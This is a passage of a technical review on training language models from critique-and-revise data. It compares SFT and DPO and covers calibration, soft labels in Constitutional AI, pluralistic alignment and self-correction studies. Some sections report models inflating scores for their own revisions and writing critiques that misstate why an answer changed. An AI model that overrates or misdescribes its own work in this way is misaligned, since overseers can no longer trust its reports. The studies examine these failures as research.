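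The risk depends on how the model represents the two answers. Razin and colleagues measure it with a score called CHES. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred answer and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. In every model tested, pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred answers more. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict the size of this drop. A light revision therefore does not necessarily cause a large drop, and it could turn help into a refusal by changing only a few words.

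In the grocery-store example from Constitutional AI, the draft offers tips for stealing and the first revised answer declines, so they differ on the point that matters. The first and last revised answers both decline and differ mainly in whether they mention the law. Training a model to prefer the last over the first could make it less likely to decline at all. A developer who paired every revision with the version before it would create many pairs this similar, especially since some critiques find nothing to correct.

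In the refusal experiment, DPO increased refusals when Razin and colleagues dropped the risky pairs and kept only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer also prevented the collapse but increased refusals less.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two answers' ratings. DPO worked worse as the gap shrank, but SFT on the better answer of each close pair still improved the model. Their method applies DPO to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 and SFT to the other 7,400 or so of the 61,000 pairs. When a draft is nearly as good as its revision, this method discards the draft and trains only on the revision.

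### How different are the two objectives?

SFT may have more in common with DPO than these comparisons suggest. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) shows mathematically that SFT also fits an implicit reward and is a special case of the same general problem as DPO. The main difference is that the KL term, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point, is constant in SFT, so it doesn't affect the updates. Lowering the learning rate partly makes up for this, and the paper reports that it improved instruction following by up to 25% in relative terms.

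In their matched comparisons, Franzone and colleagues and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues each used the same learning rate for SFT and DPO. That keeps the conditions equal, but the rate may not suit both methods equally well. Part of SFT's disadvantage could therefore come from poorly controlled updates rather than the missing draft.

However, the theory concerns the training objective and cannot restore missing data. A model trained by SFT has an implicit reward for the rejected draft, but that reward depends on how the network generalizes from the revised answer. DPO also relies on final answers more than its loss suggests. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that developers who lack a suitable reference model first fit one to the preferred answers. In a critique-and-revise pipeline, developers would run SFT on the revised answers, then DPO on the same answers paired with their drafts. The first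 step brings the model close to the revised answers, and the KL penalty in the second limits how far training on the pairs can move it away from them.

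## What happens to uncertainty and disagreement?

Neither a revised answer nor an ordinary preference pair records how close the decision was. When a reviser warns a would-be novelist about the main risk of quitting a job, the answer may hide the reviser's doubt about a fact, such as how many first novels earn the writer a living. Even a reviser who knows the facts may be unsure whether naming the risk is better than first asking about savings. The answer may also hide disagreement among people who are each certain of their view. For example, six in ten might want an assistant to be frank, while the other four want encouragement.

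A probability of 0.6 could describe any of these cases. Better evidence can settle a question of fact, and a clearer principle may settle the reviser's doubt, but neither would make the ten people agree. A model that turns their split into "frankness is right, with 60% confidence" has learned something false, since nobody in the group is 60% sure.

Doubt can appear in a model's probabilities and in its words. Suppose the revised answer says that writers' incomes vary widely and that people disagree about how much security to give up for creative work. SFT raises the probability of those sentences like any others, so training on a single final answer can teach a model to express doubt. But the model may also start hedging on questions that nobody disputes. Conversely, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the frank answer and 0.3 to praise has kept the reviser's doubt, but each user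 sees only one answer, which may sound completely sure.

### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort a model's $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

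The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each predicted probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose three models each judge which of two answers is less harmful in 20 cases. Each is right 15 times, but they express different levels of confidence.

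| Confidence given | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in ten cases, 0.6 in the other ten | 10 of 10, then 5 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.135 |
| 0.75 in every case | 15 of 20 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 1 in every case | 15 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model that always gives 0.75 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. The Brier score is better for the model that separates easy cases from hard ones, even though its confidence is slightly off in both groups. Where people disagree about which answer is right, evaluators can instead compare the model's probability for each answer with the share of people who prefer it.

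### Calibration after SFT and after preference training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made it widely known that preference training can worsen calibration. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the version trained with human feedback was not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in four open models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, with expected calibration errors of 14% to 20% on multiple-choice questions.

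*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six more recent models on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in 57 subjects. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22 in normal chat use, although accuracy improved. Most of the increase came from instruction tuning, and a smaller part came from the chat format. Instruction tuning usually combines SFT with preference training, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two raised ECE.

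*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) includes one family of models that separates the effects of SFT and DPO. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues asked each model the same question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A pretrained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than a version with both SFT and DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated.

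Their explanation is that a model trained on cross-entropy loss should correct its confidence if the correction is easy to learn. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on that group would lower its loss. DPO and reinforcement learning use other objectives, which don't guarantee the same pressure to correct confidence.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran the closest comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data from seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, with SFT, DPO or GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

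| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did far better than either alternative. But DPO did not raise ECE here, probably because earlier reinforcement learning had already made the starting model overconfident. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE under DPO to accuracy rising closer to the model's confidence, which stayed high. The lower AUROC supports this explanation because it means DPO made the model's confidence less useful for spotting errors.

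SFT doesn't always make a model's confidence a better guide to the quality of its outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests whether better outputs get higher confidence, which is closer to what AUROC measures than to what ECE measures. Across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure in translation, question answering and mathematics, SFT weakened this relationship in 112 cases and strengthened it in 104. Nothing about the model beforehand predicted which would happen. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After SFT, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

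The labels probably explain much of the difference. Cross-entropy calibrates a model to the answers in its training data. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, those answers were correct, and the data included questions about whether the model's own answer was right, so a model that matched the data learned how often it was right. Revised answers that record only the reviser's first choice lack this information. If that choice is the best answer only 60% of the time, a model that matches the revised answers perfectly is overconfident.

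In the direct comparisons, preference training does worse than SFT on calibration, but SFT on final answers doesn't guarantee good calibration either. These tests all used questions with known answers, and they didn't measure whether a model's confidence about values is justified.

### What models say about their confidence

Asking a model how sure it is would be a simple way to recover the reviser's doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by showing models the four possible answers to a question and asking about each one separately. In normal chat use, the average expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.29 when they took confidence from the probability of the token "true", 0.61 when the model stated a percentage, and 0.50 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Three of the four answers are always wrong, so a model that expresses confidence in whatever it is shown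 does badly on this test. The researchers also cite earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, so the ranking may depend on the models and the form of the question.

The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when a user had supplied it. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the token probability and 27 for the verbal scale. A reviser that rates its own revision will probably overstate its confidence too. Developers could reduce the effect by presenting the revision as somebody else's text, which improved calibration in these experiments without retraining.

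### Remedies

Xiao and colleagues restored calibration with more SFT, training the four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose slightly. On a held-out science test, ECE fell from 9–13% to 2–7%. The models kept their ability to tell preferred from rejected answers. Training on the text of the questions as well as the answers raised accuracy much more, to about 90% in one test, but calibration became poor again unless they added a penalty for miscalibration.

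Another remedy is to smooth the hard targets during SFT. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) argue in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that this can preserve calibration, though it works much less well in some settings, which they link to the model's hidden size and vocabulary. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to preference pairs with uncertain labels and reports lower ECE and Brier scores than either SFT or plain DPO. *BaseCal* (2026) uses a model's pretrained version to recover better confidence estimates without changing the trained model, so developers have a good reason to keep the pretrained version.

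Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward asks for it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing always pays. A method called RLCR, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes, has the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer and adds a Brier term to the reward:

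$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 0.6 and 0.40 when it states 1, so the reward is higher when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested several rewards of this type on 965 forecasting questions, and all of them gave lower ECE and Brier scores than the original model. Unlike a forecast, a question about frankness and encouragement has no outcome to check the answer against.

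### Soft, hard and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

The second stage of Constitutional AI is a rare case in which researchers compared hard and soft labels for values. A feedback model chose between answers marked (A) and (B). Bai and colleagues trained the preference model either on the feedback model's probabilities for the two letters (soft labels) or on those probabilities rounded to 1 and 0 (hard labels).

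The soft labels gave "much better results than hard labels". Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. On their test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the feedback model's probabilities tracked its accuracy reasonably well. But they report no scores comparing soft and hard labels, and list soft labels among several changes that seemed to help, judging by the quality of the answers.

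The loss shows why the difference could be large. With a label $q$ for answer A, and $\Delta$ for A's lead over B in the preference model's score, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - q) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when the lead $\Delta$ equals $\ln \frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the label. That lead is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 2.2 for a label of 0.9. For a label of 1, the loss keeps falling however large the lead gets, even if the feedback model was almost undecided.

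Bai and colleagues also had a feedback model reason step by step before choosing. For larger models, this chain-of-thought reasoning made the choices more accurate, but it removed most of the uncertainty from the soft labels. The model usually ended its reasoning by naming the better option, so it gave the matching letter a probability close to 1. The researchers first clamped the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly. A range of 40% to 60% helped more, and they used it for their main results. Without clamping, the final models learned to give more extreme responses.

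The overconfidence comes from reading the probability too late. The feedback model's overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the reasoning texts $c$ it might have written:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x) \, P(A \mid x, c)$$

Suppose 60% of these reasoning texts would favour A and 40% would favour B, and that each leaves the model 99% sure of its conclusion. The average probability assigned to A is $0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \approx 0.6$, but a developer who samples only one text sees either 0.99 or 0.01. The model's uncertainty shows up only as differences between texts, and Bai and colleagues note that they would have needed several texts per label to recover it.

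Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues support this account. When pretrained models reasoned through each school mathematics problem 50 times, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it, so by this measure the models were underconfident. Reasoning therefore doesn't remove the spread between samples, though averaging over samples may not give well-calibrated labels either. In Constitutional AI, the choice of feedback model may have added to the problem. The labels without reasoning came from a pretrained model, while the labels with reasoning came from a model trained on human feedback, which often damages calibration by itself.

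Clamping limits the damage but doesn't restore the lost uncertainty. Labels of 0.99 and 0.7 both become 0.6, so nearly every comparison trains the preference model toward the same small score gap of 0.41, whether the choice was close or obvious. For a label of 1, clamping at 60% is the same as label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.8$. The improvement must have come mostly from keeping the preference model's scores moderate. The model trained on clamped labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on ordinary soft labels.

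### Why soft labels may not keep answers varied

A soft label can give a preference model the right degree of doubt, and the next step can still remove it. Take the question of frankness or encouragement, where people split 60 to 40, and suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either answer. The preference model correctly learns a lead of 0.41 for frankness. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of the frank answer by

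$$e^{0.41/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the frank answer are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1. The trained model gives that answer 98% of the time, although four people in ten prefer the other one. It would keep the 60–40 split only with $\beta = 1$. DPO with a soft label of 0.6 has the same solution. SFT on answers sampled in a 60–40 ratio would learn that ratio directly.

Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and argue that it spreads to unrelated questions. A model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies also puts nearly all of it on one of the four options in an exam question, whether or not that option is right. Collapse can also affect style. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, many replies to red-team prompts included the same reassurance, "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

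Users can still see a range of views when fine-tuning makes a model's answers more alike, because each answer may include more than one view. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five answers to each of a set of disputed yes-or-no questions from the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2. The pretrained model's answers mostly took one side. The chat model's answers resembled each other more, but most of them presented both sides.

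Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, name these two forms of variety and add a third. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model can take on a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population does, so if 70% of that population holds an opinion, the model expresses it 70% of the time.

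A single revised answer can teach Overton pluralism, because a reviser can include several views in it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains fairly small models to do this with a reward for covering different viewpoints. Distributional pluralism requires information about how common each view is, which one answer doesn't usually include.

### Fitting the share of people who prefer each answer

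Preference datasets often start with this information and then lose it. Several people compare the same two answers, and the developers keep only the majority's choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train on the vote shares instead. They replace the single reward function with a small weighted group of them, each of which ranks answers in its own way. The group's prediction for a pair is the total weight of the reward functions that rank the first answer higher:

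$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)\big]$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, $\hat p$ equals the share of people who prefer $y_1$. Suppose again that 60% prefer frankness. A single reward function must rank one answer higher, so it predicts 1 or 0, and its squared error is at least $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$. Two reward functions with opposite rankings and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have no error. Developers can then train a separate language model on each reward function, so averaging doesn't remove the minority view before reinforcement learning begins.

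Finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally hard even for one prompt, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small group can come close. The number of reward functions needed to bring the average squared error down to $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people voted. Their practical method adds one reward function at a time, training the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error. If the first ranks frankness higher, its error on the pair is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, which pushes the next towards encouragement. After each step they adjust all the weights.

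The tests used four datasets, one with simulated judges instead of human ones, and reward models built from Llama-3-8B. The average majority ranged from 63% to 84% of judges across the datasets, so there was considerable disagreement to learn. On prompts outside the training set, groups of just two to four reward functions had a lower error than the best possible single function, which would always side with the majority. Improvement levelled off at around six functions.

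That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds because it treats a single reward function as a yes-or-no judge, while an ordinary preference model trained on soft labels can also predict 0.6 for a pair. A stronger reason to use a group of reward functions is that a single score leads to one dominant answer in the later training step. Halpern and colleagues did not train language models on the different reward functions, but they used each one to pick among 100 sampled answers, and the rankings differed.

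Vote shares are also noisy and incomplete. With four voters per pair and a true share of 0.6, the observed share has an expected squared error of $0.6 \times 0.4 / 4 = 0.06$, so even a model that predicts the true share perfectly would have that much error when scored against observed shares. Shares also don't show who voted for what. If 60% prefer frankness about a novel and 60% prefer it about a medical treatment, the proportion who prefer it in both cases could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Collecting shares on more pairs like these can't determine that proportion without a record of who cast each vote, which many datasets leave out.

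### Training on opinion distributions

Surveys provide much larger samples of opinion. On one Pew Research Center question, 53.8% of Americans called education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority and 3.9% opposed it. A hard label would record only "top priority" and drop the views of nearly half the respondents.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match such distributions on about 1,500 questions. The paper measured error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Confusing "top priority" with "important" therefore counts as a smaller error than confusing it with opposition. On new questions the average distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for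 the original model. Raising the original model's temperature, which spreads its answers more evenly, reduced the distance only to 0.17, so the trained model had learned something about which opinions are common, not just to be less sure.

The learning also carried over between subjects. Jo trained separate models on eight topics and tested each on the others, and the match improved in all but one combination. Training on politics or on COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions. This is a fairly mild test of value generalization because the topics overlap, and some religion and politics questions are nearly identical. The experiment shows that soft targets for opinions generalize, but it doesn't show how much better they generalize than hard targets, because no model was trained on majority answers for comparison.

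*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used survey data to correct models' predicted distributions and tested the correction on a dataset that was not used to train it. In one such test, Llama-3-70B's agreement score rose from 73.1 to 84.6. In another, the score of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B stayed at about 83.5. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a third approach, which fine-tunes a model to minimise the KL divergence between its probabilities for the first answer token and each country's distribution of responses in national opinion surveys.

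Matching distributions had side effects in Jo's experiments. After training on the opinion questions, the model became less certain and less accurate on MMLU, where each question has one right answer. Jo suspects that the model learned to spread probability over the letters A to D and carried this over to MMLU, which has the same format. A second model, trained on the spread of answers from the game show Family Feud, improved on MMLU but got worse at writing. It ended about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without the punchline, probably because its training answers were only a few words long.

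### When a model should learn one answer

The MMLU result points to the main objection to preserving every spread of opinion. Matching the distribution of people's answers makes sense when the question is about what people think, but on a question of fact those answers are at best evidence of what is true. Even if many people believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, an assistant should not repeat the claim to the same share of its users.

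The objection is stronger for safety. Suppose one person in ten thinks an assistant should help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. A model that matched this distribution would help one time in ten, but a user who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting help at least once. Halpern and colleagues accept that people share a common standard on some matters, such as safety, and that their method is meant for other matters. They also show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reward function can agree with most people on nearly everything and still reward dangerous answers on one subject.

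On sensitive political questions, the majority's answer and an answer drawn at random from the population may both be unsuitable. Halpern and colleagues consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, safer, though they warn that the framing of an answer meant to be neutral can still favour one side. A reviser can write a neutral answer and SFT can teach it, so a single final answer may be the right target for these questions.

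Developers have to decide how to handle disagreement before they discard the individual votes. A majority label is the same whether the vote was 51% or unanimous, so it doesn't show which questions people disagree about. A developer who keeps the votes can train the model to match the split in votes on questions of taste, follow the evidence on questions of fact, and impose one answer where safety requires it.

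## What if the reviser makes mistakes?

The reviser may fail to write a good answer even when everyone agrees on what one would be. SFT still raises the probability of the revised answer. Once developers have discarded the draft and the critique, a bad revision looks like any other training example.

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions in Constitutional AI with preference models trained on human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell, while a score combining the two rose. Some loss of helpfulness was intended, because the most helpful reply to a red-team prompt is often the harmful one. But a lower helpfulness score doesn't show whether a revision withheld only tips for stealing or harmless advice as well. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was harder to see by reading them. Bai and colleagues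 also warn that preference model scores become less reliable at high values, and the later revisions score in that range.

### Wrong critiques and acceptable revisions

When Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally more harmless than the drafts. In the grocery-store example, the second revised answer calls stealing "unethical and illegal", but the third critique wrongly faults it for not pointing out that theft is illegal. The reviser then moved "illegal" to the front of the sentence and added a plea not to commit a crime, which still produced an acceptable answer.

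Bai and colleagues also had models revise their drafts without writing a critique first. Small models' revisions were less harmless without the critique. Large models' revisions were almost as harmless, though those with a critique always scored slightly higher. If a large model would have written much the same revision without the critique, the critique may not state the real reason for the change. Discarding such a critique loses less than it seems to, and training on it could teach the model to make false complaints.

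### How much harm survives revision?

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of revising answers to 1,000 adversarial prompts. One was the Constitutional AI loop, run four times with randomly drawn principles. The other used a single round and replaced the principles with articles of the French Penal Code. A classifier first sorted each prompt into one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination, and the reviser then received the matching articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers each judged harmful, with GPT-5 first.

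| Model | Draft | Four Constitutional AI rounds | One round with legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 / 66.3 | 14.5 / 19.2 | 3.6 / 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3 / 66.0 | 14.9 / 19.2 | 5.0 / 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 / 94.1 | 29.5 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 30.3 |

The legal method did better in every comparison and took less than half the time, but it is unclear whether using law explains the better results. The legal method usually gave the reviser a rule that fitted the prompt, whereas choosing principles at random can pair a principle about young children with a question about fraud. The legal method's revision prompt also ruled out harm "even in a fictional or creative context", which is useful against prompts that disguise their purpose.

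The results give little information about whether the revised answers were still useful. Delage and colleagues asked the judges for a second score that took usefulness into account, but in every case that score equals 100 minus the percentage of harmful answers.

The experiment did not include training a model on the revisions, so it measures the quality of the targets, not what a student would learn from them. Even so, GPT-5 classified about one in seven answers from the two stronger models as still harmful after four rounds of Constitutional AI. An unfiltered training set would include those answers, and SFT would make the student more likely to produce them.

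### From Self-Refine to SCoRe

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), an early study of self-revision, had one model write an answer, give itself feedback and rewrite the answer, for up to four rounds and without any training. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. In mathematics, scores hardly changed because the model rarely noticed its errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the math problems.

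Feedback mattered more in Self-Refine than in Constitutional AI. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. One likely reason for the difference is that a revision request in Constitutional AI already specifies the kind of content to remove. Self-Refine also kept all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt so the model could avoid repeating mistakes. In Constitutional AI, each round started from the latest revision alone, so the reviser couldn't see the earlier history even before the developers discarded it.

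*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that self-correction lowered accuracy when nobody told the model whether its answer was wrong. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. When the correct answers were used to stop the revisions once the model was right, the score rose to 97.5%.

Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to a weak first prompt. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that the model had to use all of them. When the first prompt included that requirement, the model scored 81.8 before any self-correction and 75.1 after it. Constitutional AI's helpful-only model was likewise shown the principle only after it had written its draft, so stating the principle at the start might have achieved some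 of what revision did. However, Huang and colleagues note that models judge whether an answer is inappropriate better than they judge their own reasoning, so these results may understate how well models can correct clearly harmful answers.

A reviser can also raise its rating of its own work without improving it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias, the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the true score. They had models refine translations for ten rounds and accepted a new version only if the model scored it higher, on a scale from −25 to 0. A human rater checked 50 translations from Yoruba to English. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points, while the quality of the translations did not measurably improve. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about healthy rats that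 had developed it. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he elaborated" and left the error in place. GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

Selection alone can make a revision look better than it is. Suppose ten revisions are all as good as the draft, and the reviser's scores for the 11 versions have independent random errors. The highest score will overstate the true quality by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. A developer who keeps the reviser's highest-rated revision is therefore partly selecting for the reviser's errors.

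If models revise badly, training them on examples of correction might help. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. All figures in the table are percentages of problems.

| SFT data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
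| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections, plus cases right both times | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus cases right both times | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

SFT mostly taught the model to leave its answers alone. In the last row, it never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. Kumar and colleagues give two reasons. The model can learn to write the best first answer it can and then barely edit it. It also learns to fix the mistakes in its training data, which an earlier version of the model made, but this skill doesn't carry over to its own new mistakes.

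The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning on the model's own current attempts. It first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would produce, then trains both with a bonus when the second improves on the first. The second attempt went from 11.2 points worse than the first to about 4.4 points better. So adding the drafts to the SFT data would probably not be enough to teach a model to correct itself.

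### Self-correction in 2025 and 2026

Newer models revise well when they can check the result. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Gemini. On logic puzzles with easily checked solutions, self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average. It helped little or not at all on tasks such as recommending a film, which need little reasoning and are hard to check. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

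*RefineBench* (2025) reports that most models gained little from five rounds of revising without feedback but improved a great deal when told what to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that DeepSeek corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors in 500 problems, so its rate is based on about five corrections.

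In research mathematics, systems such as Aletheia write, verify and revise whole proofs, but *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes them as prone to subtle gaps when they evaluate their own long proofs. Some newer systems work around this problem by dividing the checking between agents. In OSVerify, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) covers, one agent proposes errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real, whereas Constitutional AI had no such check on its critiques.

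The evidence on moral questions is mixed. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that performance stabilises over repeated rounds of self-correction, as the instructions activate moral concepts and reduce the model's uncertainty. But a stable answer can still be wrong, and some of the lost uncertainty may have been justified. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, argue that moral self-correction is superficial and that models can recognise that an output is immoral but struggle to identify the cause. That would be consistent with a reviser writing an acceptable answer after a mistaken critique.

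Training on final answers may be part of the problem. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) discusses earlier work by Tsui on a "blind spot", in which models miss errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui traced it to a shortage of correction sequences in instruction-tuning data, and a dataset of final revised answers contains none.

### When another round makes things worse

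Whether revision helps depends heavily on how good the drafts already are. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this in a short formula. Let $a$ be the share of drafts that are right, $r$ the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes, and $h$ the share of right drafts that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,r - a\,h$$

Suppose a reviser fixes 40% of bad drafts and spoils 5% of good ones. If only 10% of the drafts are good, as might be the case for a helpful-only model on red-team prompts, revision raises the share of good answers by 35.5 points. If 95% are already good, the same reviser lowers the share by almost 3 points. A revision step that worked well on drafts from 2022 could therefore make a better model's drafts worse overall.

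Tianzhu Zhang tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Even where average accuracy rose, revision made many correct answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points in mathematics but lost 19.1% of the answers it had first got right.

If $r$ and $h$ stay the same from round to round, the share of right answers approaches

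$$a^* = \frac{r}{r + h}$$

The limit for the reviser above is 89%, however many rounds it runs. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, which gives a limit of about 87%. Its accuracy started above that limit, at 89.3%, and one round of revision lowered it to 88.2%.

The same calculation applies to repeated self-training, where each new model learns from the revised answers of the last and then writes the next drafts, provided that each model reproduces the mix of good and bad answers in its data. The result is worst for faults that the reviser cannot recognise, because $r$ and the limit are then both zero. If a reviser adds such a fault to 2% of sound answers in each round, 18% of answers will have it after ten rounds, and eventually all of them will. Real rates would change between rounds, but the share of faulty answers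 could still only grow, because no step removes the fault.

### A fault that the reviser added

Xue Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B shows both the benefit of revised answers and the harm from their flaws. After SFT on final revised answers and then DPO, the success rate of attacks on the model fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that drop came in the second turn, where the score fell by a full point.

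The model also repeated its closing sentences in a loop, which Xue Zhang traces to repeated emojis in the final revisions. Zhang suggests that the small model copied the repetition without distinguishing emojis from sentences. This explanation is plausible, but there was no second run on cleaned data to confirm it.

Pairing each revision with its draft would not have solved this. Let $s$ stand for everything the two texts share, $f$ for the correction and $e$ for a fault that the reviser added. If we treat these as separate parts that add up, SFT trains the model towards $s + f + e$, and a preference pair trains it towards

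$$(s + f + e) - s = f + e$$

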